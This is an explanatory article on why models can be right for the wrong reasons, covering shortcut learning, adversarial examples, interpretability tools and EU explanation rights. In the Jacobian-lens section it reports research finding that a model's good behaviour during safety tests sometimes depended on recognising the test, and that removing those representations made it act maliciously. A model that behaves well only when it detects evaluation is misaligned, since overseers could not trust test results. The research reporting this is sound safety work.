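Claude Fable 5.1 was right more often than any other model tested, but when it wasn't right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer correct answers and abstained much more often. Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, Claude scores 68 points and Gemini 59. Deducting 3 points for each error would give Gemini about 45 points and Claude about 2 for the same answers.

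A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing a lot. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a lowest rate of 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The questions have changed since then, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the best current models appear to be much better at abstaining.

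## Why can a model be right for the wrong reason?

A classifier can label photos correctly by relying on something other than the labelled object. Most ImageNet photos labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most labelled "tench", a kind of fish, show someone holding the fish, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A network that recognises flowers and anglers would get many of these photos right.

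A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training set but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of the same problem, which is that models rely on shortcuts. It adds that education researchers and psychologists who study animals know of similar problems.

### Why training favours shortcuts

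The loss measures only errors on the training set. Gradient descent therefore trains the model to rely on a feature if doing so reduces those errors, whether the feature belongs to the object or merely accompanies it.

Suppose a classifier sorts photos of cats and dogs. In the training set, 95% of the cats are indoors and 95% of the dogs are outdoors. The network also extracts the animal's shape, which indicates the right animal in 85% of photos, and errors from the two cues are independent. When the classifier is used on new photos, the background matches the animal only 50% of the time.

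To minimise the loss, the classifier has to weight each cue by its log-odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for background and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for shape. Whenever the cues disagree, it therefore follows the background. A cat outdoors with a clearly catlike shape scores 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21 for cat, so the classifier labels it "dog".

| Cues used | Training loss | Accuracy, backgrounds as in training | Accuracy in use |
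|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.42 | 85% | 85% |
| Background only | 0.20 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.14 | 95% | 50% |

Training favours the last classifier, although it does no better than guessing in use. The classifier is perfectly calibrated with the training backgrounds, but its confidence still averages 88% in use, which gives little warning of the failure.

Here the network relies on the background because it is the more reliable cue. A network can also rely on a shortcut because it is easier to extract. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes this as a general tendency of networks. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated an earlier test of this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. In one version of the training set, both halves always matched the label. The network could have used either, but it relied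 on the digit, and its accuracy fell to 0% on the worst group of test images in which the halves disagreed. A likely reason is that once the network can predict the right label from the digit with high confidence, the gradients are close to zero, so it learns little more from the other half.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that the networks had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from.

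They rebuilt the kind of training set that the earlier groups had used, with 408 positive X-rays from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They also used a second dataset, meant to be fairer, in which the positive and negative X-rays both came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The table shows how well the networks ranked positive X-rays above negative ones, measured by AUROC.

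| Training set | Held-out X-rays from the same dataset | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, websites and American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost at least half of their advantage over guessing when the hospitals changed. The Valencia networks did no better than the others, probably because their positive and negative X-rays still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

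DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models had the same gap. So did models tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, which makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

The researchers also edited the X-rays. Radiographers mark the left or right side of an image with a small letter, and the letter's style differed between the sources. Pasting the marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one raised the model's probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four had a larger effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the probability. These tests used single images, so they show that the marker and the shoulders can strongly affect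 a diagnosis, but not how often they determine one.

The networks probably learned something about the disease too. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, it altered the side markers and image borders but also made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does.

Allen School (2021), the university department's account of the work, quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent. Later work suggests the datasets were a large part of the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a popular open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task Using Chest X-ray* (2022) reported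 a model with an AUROC of 0.82 on later X-rays from its own hospitals and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. Because the model performed about as well on outside data, its 0.82 is more believable than the much higher 0.992.

### Shortcuts in newer medical models

Similar problems persist in current models. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.940 when a drain was present and 0.770 when it was not. Patients without a drain are the ones who may still need a diagnosis, so the average score overstates how useful the network is. The paper also cites a study that found much the same in several CLIP-based models that had not been trained specifically for the task.

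A 2026 experiment varied the strength of a shortcut. Photoacoustic scanners, which use light and sound to image tissue, leave a device-specific trace in their images. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes a disease classifier trained on data in which device and disease were correlated. The classifier did well only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and its AUROC dropped sharply otherwise. A classifier trained without the correlation performed about equally well on every test set. Because only the correlation changed, this is better evidence of its effect than a comparison between hospitals, which differ in many ways.

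Shortcuts matter more in large pretrained models, because a shortcut in the representation can affect every task that engineers build on it, as *SHORTKIT-ML* points out. But a representation can encode the hospital without the classifier using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an attempt to remove information about the hospital from UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. The AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for identifying the disease. The disease classifier therefore didn't need most of what UNI encoded about the hospital. It is hard to say whether the small loss came from removing a shortcut or from removing something medically relevant.

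### Refitting only the last layer

In the cat and dog example, the network extracts the animal's shape, but it gets outdoor cats wrong because its output layer gives the background more weight than the shape. Engineers could fix this by refitting the output layer on photos in which half the cats and half the dogs are outdoors. In those photos, the background's log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the new layer would give the background no weight. Accuracy in use would rise from 50% to 85%, and accuracy with the training backgrounds would fall from 95% to 85%.

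Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether real networks can learn the right feature and still rely on the wrong one. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photos of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the mismatched background. The researchers measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird type and background. An ordinary network classified 73.8% of images correctly in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network classified 93.7% correctly in its worst group. It had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds were causing it to misclassify some of them.

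They then replaced the output layer with one fitted on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group, and kept all the other weights the same.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
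| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mentions of groups such as Christians | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average falls because it weights each group by how common it was in training, and the shortcut helped on the common groups, as in the example. The gains for the worst groups were about as large as those from Group DRO, a leading method that retrains the whole network and requires a group label for every training example.

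This is strong evidence that the needed feature was often present but outweighed, though the result doesn't hold in every case. In the test with two-part images, a new output layer recovered the harder feature well when the digit matched the label 99% of the time or less, but not when the digit always matched and the other half showed a car or a truck. The Waterbirds network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it was trained on images with the shortcut. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

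Refitting only the last layer can also fall well short of retraining the whole network. When an object's texture conflicts with its shape, a network trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos from 76.0% to 65.1%.

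The main practical limit is that someone has to know what the shortcut is and find examples that break it. In medicine, this often takes a lot of labelling by experts, according to *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025). Several later methods try to reduce this work. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a 2023 method that refits the last layer on held-back training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss, since they are more likely to break the shortcut. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) presents another method that aims to work without group labels. Neither method could have worked on the first COVID-19 dataset, because none of its examples broke the link between source and diagnosis.

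### Adversarial examples

Networks respond to visible cues, such as a background or a side marker, and also to patterns that people can't see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give the wrong answer.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a model's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of them, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker changes every value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. The score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 3.1, enough to lower the probability of cat from 95% to 47%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.06.

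This explains how such attacks are possible, but not why networks have weights that respond to invisible patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are useful. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

which means that it is correlated with the label. It is robust if it stays correlated after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

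E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a faint texture averages 0.1 in photos of cats and −0.1 in photos of dogs. The texture helps a network tell them apart, but a change of 0.2, too small for a person to see, gives a cat photo the texture of a dog photo. The texture is therefore a useful but non-robust feature. The network learns it because ordinary training only reduces the loss.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photo from CIFAR-10 slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A photo that clearly showed a dog might now have the label "cat", so the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these photos and tested it on normal photos with the correct labels.

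| Training set | Accuracy on normal test photos |
|---|---|
| Normal photos and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photos, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photos, each class always changed to the same other class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that relied on visible features would call normal dogs cats. To reach 43.7% in the last result, the network must have learned from the invisible changes, and those must resemble patterns in normal photos. However, the changes can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. A separate analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version.

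In a second experiment, researchers rebuilt the training photos to contain mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these photos produced a network that was partly resistant to attacks, which suggests that vulnerability to attacks comes partly from the data.

### Competing explanations

Others accept these results but disagree about what the invisible features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as Ilyas and colleagues claim. It argues that if they were, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

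Another explanation is interference between overlapping features (superposition). *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that the image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 classes from only 512 dimensions. Few features are active at once in natural photos, so interference stays small, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.044. If an attacker picks 200 unrelated features that overlap positively with "dog" and raises each by 0.1, the reading for "dog" rises by 200 × 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.88, almost as much as if a dog were present at strength 1.

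This would explain why adversarial changes usually look like noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the idea in three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause, though it is unlikely to be the only one. If the changes exploited only the overlaps in one network, a new network trained on them should not do well on normal photos, unless networks trained on similar data overlap their features in similar ways.

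There is also direct evidence of more than one kind of adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal photos. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and separates them from examples that use non-robust features.

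The usual defence is adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging small change to each training photo and trains on the changed version:

loss = E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)]

Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to adversarial examples, but it can lower their accuracy on normal photos because they have to give up useful features. It also covers only the kinds of change included in the search for adversarial examples during training. The problem remains unsolved, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* still describes adversarial examples as present in essentially all neural networks.

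### What held-out accuracy can and cannot show

Held-out accuracy estimates how often a model will be right on new data from the same source, but only if the training and test data are properly separated. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a model for eye diseases with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but some patients had images in both the training and test sets. In an experiment that kept all of each patient's images in the same set, the average AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and F1, a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. In a small clinical test, the model was right in 64.7% of 68 cases.

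Models usually do worse on data from other sources, though not always by much. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data, 24% of them by more than 10%. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* includes a chest-scan classifier whose AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

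A model that performs well at a new hospital may still not be detecting the disease, because some shortcuts also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If COVID-19 is more common among male patients at both, a model that detects only sex will predict the disease better than chance at both.

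A more informative test measures accuracy separately on examples that break a suspected shortcut. Among 1,000 held-out photos of cats and dogs, about 50 have the unusual background. A classifier that follows the background labels 95% of the 1,000 correctly but none of the 50. A classifier that recognises 95% of animals on any background also labels 95% of the 1,000 correctly, but it gets about 47 of the 50 right. Scoring the 50 separately therefore distinguishes two classifiers with the same overall accuracy, but someone must first think to check the background.

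## Can we read from a representation why a decision was made?

People who suspect that a classifier relies on a shortcut can test it on photos where the shortcut fails. Researchers would also like to look at the model's activations and find out which features led to a decision, without guessing them first. Some of their methods show only that a layer encodes a property, while others show that the model uses it.

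### Probes and control tasks

To train a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through a model and, without changing its weights, fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from the activations at one layer. They measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. There were 45 possible tags, such as singular noun and past-tense verb.

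A probe can label parts of speech well even if the layer encodes only which word it has received. With enough capacity and training data, the probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "purrs" is a verb.

Hewitt and Liang therefore proposed control tasks. They gave each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only word by word. Its selectivity is

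selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that good at memorising could have scored well even if ELMo didn't encode the tags. Using only 10 hidden units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably make them more selective.

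Control tasks can also change which layer seems to encode a property better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may predict real tags better from the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what control tasks measure. Its method, which prompts the language model for the tags, was 94.28% accurate on real tags and 74.48% on random ones. Judged by the gap between those scores, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A representation can help a probe predict random tags, because each tag depends only on the word and representations encode words. Control tasks rest on the assumption that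 it can't, so they attribute any success on random tags to the probe. Low selectivity therefore makes a probe's accuracy hard to interpret, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also argues, but doesn't prove that the property is missing.

Even a selective probe can't show that the model uses the property it detects. The Waterbirds networks encoded the type of bird well enough for a new output layer to identify it, but their original output layers often relied on the background.

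### Important features that are hard to see

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to look for. To find others, researchers often use principal component analysis, which picks out the directions along which activations vary most. This assumes that the features with the most variation matter most.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which that assumption fails. They trained a small network to predict two independent yes-or-no features of each input. One feature was a linear function of the input and the other was highly nonlinear. The network predicted both perfectly on held-out data, but the linear feature explained over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the nonlinear feature only about 5%. The first few principal components separated inputs by the linear feature but barely by the nonlinear one.

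Two features can vary by different amounts and still affect the output equally, because the output layer can rescale them. Suppose the easy answer moves the representation by 3 or −3 along one axis, and the hard answer moves it by 1 or −1 along a perpendicular axis. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy answer accounts for 90% of the total. If the output layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3, both scores range from −3 to 3.

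The same imbalance can distort comparisons between networks. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Even networks trained on the same hard question didn't look very similar to one another. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the similarity between separately trained models could come from easy features that dominate all of them, but that it could also reflect real limits on which representations work.

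They trace the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Another cause is that networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in incompatible ways. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of A and B is true. One network could have a unit for "A without B" and another for "B without A", and add them. A second network could have units for "A or B" and "A and B", and subtract the second from the first. The first network gives the same activations when both are true as when neither is, while the second gives the same activations for A alone as for B alone. Each network discards a distinction the other keeps, so no transformation can fully convert one representation into the other, even though the answers always match.

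These experiments used small networks and artificial data, but Lampinen and colleagues cite similar results from larger models trained on more natural data. The easy features found by analysing representations do affect behaviour, so they don't conclude that such analysis is useless. They worry that researchers may mistake the visible part of a computation for all of it.

Homomorphic encryption, an extreme case, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step works correctly, but anyone without the key sees only meaningless numbers. A system can therefore compute with information that it never stores in a readable form. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, so this example shows what is possible rather than what trained networks are likely to do.

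### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each part of an input by how much it supposedly mattered to the output. The simplest kind for images uses the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. Unlike a probe, a saliency map is based on the model's own output, so in principle it can give some evidence of what the model used.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed maps for a trained image classifier, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and computed the maps again. A map that explains the classifier's decisions should change completely, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely changed when the later layers became random. They still showed a clean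 outline of the object, much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

A map that looks sensible to a person is therefore weak evidence, because objects have edges whether or not the classifier uses them. A map that passes the test can also be wrong. Suppose whiskers and ears each add 1 to the score for "cat", and the score is capped at 1. The sum before the cap is 2, so a small change to either leaves the score at 1, and the gradient is zero for both. A gradient map would omit both, even though they are the only evidence used and removing them would lower the score to 0.

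### Removing, adding and swapping activations

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see what happens to the output. The toy classifier's last hidden layer can illustrate several ways to do this. The layer's first activation separates cats from the other two classes and averages 0 across the training photos.

| Intervention | Representation | Probability of cat |
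|---|---|---|
| Remove: set the clear cat photo's first activation to the average, 0 | (1.5, 0.5) → (0, 0.5) | 97% → 26% |
| Add: shift the ambiguous photo towards cat by 0.5 | (0.5, 0.8) → (1.0, 0.8) | 51% → 83% |
| Swap: give the clear photo the ambiguous photo's first activation | (1.5, 0.5) → (0.5, 0.5) | 97% → 62% |

Researchers can remove an activation (ablation), add to it (steering), or replace it with one copied from another run (patching). If the output changes as a result, then it depends on that activation. A probe cannot establish this dependence.

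However, an intervention can push a model into a state that no real input produces. With the same scatter of training photos as before, the removal leaves the clear cat photo 3.2 standard deviations from the nearest class average, outside the range that covers about 95% of each class. In the layer before, darkening the clear cat photo by subtracting (1, 0.5, 0.5) from (2, 0.5, 0) gives (1, 0, −0.5), and no photo could produce the −0.5 because units in that layer can't output negative numbers.

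The toy output layer only adds and multiplies, so it handles such points predictably. A deep network has many nonlinear layers after the intervention, and those layers were never trained on these activations. The output may then reflect how the network responds to unrealistic values rather than how it normally decides. Patching reduces this problem because each copied value comes from a real input, but it can still combine values that never occur together, such as the activations for a cat's ears and a car's wheels. Keeping changes within the range that real inputs produce also helps.

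Large interventions have another weakness, which Lampinen and colleagues call causal preemption. Adding (10, 0) to the average dog moves it to (9, 1.73), where the classifier assigns a probability of nearly 1 to cat. The second activation matters a lot for ordinary photos, but the added vector is large enough to overwhelm it, so someone could wrongly conclude that only the first activation matters. Researchers also tend to choose their targets with tools such as principal component analysis, so they may never test a feature that those tools miss.

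Probes can be used to predict the results of interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) patched hidden states from a language model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict which patches would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained new probes after shuffling the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This control is more convincing than purely random labels because it tests whether the probes relied only on position.

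### Concept vectors

If a direction in the activations corresponds to a concept, people could use it to monitor a model and to steer it. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such directions. *Science* published a later version in 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

The method uses recursive feature machines, which are the reweighted kernel machines that Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied to tabular data. Here the inputs are a language model's activations at the last token of each prompt, and the labels state whether the prompt contains a concept. The kernel is

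K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and M starts as the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally. Each round replaces M with the average gradient outer product of the machine's predictions. The concept vector is the direction with the most weight at the end, and some concepts get several vectors.

Beaglehole and colleagues do this separately at every layer. To monitor the model, they measure how far a new prompt's activations extend along each layer's concept vectors, and train a final predictor on all these measurements. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough for a concept.

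One test was to detect hallucinated answers in a benchmark called HaluEval. The first three rows of the table use the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.8% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% |
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the answers | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked to judge the answers | 60.0% |

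Reading Llama's activations worked far better than asking Llama for a judgement, so the model encoded information that its judgements didn't reflect. Ordinary linear probes achieved most of this improvement, and the new method added only about one percentage point.

The comparison with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, also favoured the detectors, because they trained on labelled examples from the benchmark while GPT-4o had only a prompt. The detectors could have learned quirks of how the benchmark's false answers were written. When the researchers reused the directions from question answering to detect hallucinations more generally, the F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.72. On another benchmark, FAVA, the best detector reached 68.4% and GPT-4o 66.9%, a gap well within the reported uncertainty.

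To steer a model, Beaglehole and colleagues add a multiple of the concept vector to the activations at every layer and every token:

new activations = old activations + ε × concept vector

Steering shifted Llama's answers towards particular human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English, and adding vectors together could combine concepts. This is stronger evidence than a detector's accuracy because it shows that a direction can change the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction to determine how it writes. The researchers also had to choose a different ε for each concept and model, and a large ε can push the activations outside their usual range.

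### Attribution graphs

An intervention tests one feature at a time, but a decision may depend on many features in many layers. An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features affect each other and the answer for a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, which approximates them using a few active features. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weakest links.

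In 2025, Anthropic researchers used such a graph to study how a model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This confirmed that the model used the intermediate step, which a probe for "Texas" alone couldn't have shown.

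The graphs leave out a lot. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. If named features account for 80% of what each of three successive layers passes on, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the total runs through named features in all three layers. When transcoder features replaced the MLPs in a small research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. The Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

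If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main job, researchers might avoid some of these errors by tracing neurons directly. They would still need to explain attention, and a graph of neurons can be just as hard to read.

### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a representation that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model says now or later:

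J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the output layer's token vectors gives one direction in the chosen layer for each token in the vocabulary.

In the toy classifier's three-unit layer, the lens direction for "cat" is (2, −2, −2). Its dot product with the clear cat photo's activations, (2, 0.5, 0), is 3, which is the photo's cat logit. The match is exact because no nonlinear function comes after that layer. In a language model, the effect of a change in the activations depends on the prompt, so the lens can only be right on average. The average is useful because it picks out what the model is generally disposed to output, rather than how it uses the information in one particular prompt.

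When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified search results as an attempt to override its instructions.

The researchers also suppressed these word-like representations. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared among them, and removing those words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise hadn't. This suggests that the model's good behaviour sometimes depended on recognising the test, which the output alone wouldn't reveal.

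Another experiment supports the link between the words in the lens and the model's decisions. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

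Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In this theory from neuroscience, the brain broadcasts selected information to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, examine the comparison in detail. The work changed partly in response to their questions, which they discussed with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds, so their commentary isn't an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which makes the tool easier to check but doesn't test the larger claims.

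The lens's main limitation in explaining decisions is that it leaves out most of the model's features. It covers only concepts that fit into a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues also describe extensions to longer phrases, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers. The words it lists are also open to interpretation. For example, "fake" may appear because the model has recognised a test or because it is processing a forged document. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the word affected the decision.

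### What the law requires

People affected by a decision usually can't inspect a model's activations, but European law gives some of them a right to an explanation. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court enforcing that decision then asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

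In *Automated credit assessment* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically exclude the customer's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake.

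The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. For example, suppose a lender accepts applicants with a score of at least 0, where

score = 0.002 × monthly income − 1.5 × unpaid bills

An applicant with an income of €1,400 and two unpaid bills scores 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, so the lender refuses her a loan. The lender could tell her that an income €100 higher, or one fewer unpaid bill, would have changed the decision. She could then check the data, dispute a bill she has paid, or work out what to do next.

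A lender could give the same explanation for a neural network without reading its representation, by changing the inputs and running the network again. This makes the Court's suggestion practical even for models that nobody fully understands. But the explanation covers only the changes the lender tried. If the network also uses the applicant's postcode and the lender never varies it, the explanation will be true but omit something she might want to challenge. Explanations that point to training examples would help her even less, since she can't correct other people's data.

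Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds another right. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, with the help of instructions from its supplier.

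Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Since the Article 86 right covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before then. The GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case doesn't depend on that classification.

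### The case for simpler models

Some researchers think that important decisions shouldn't depend on models that need a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019, arguing that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. A simplified explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the model's decisions for the other 10%. Even where the two agree, they may use different data to reach the same answer.

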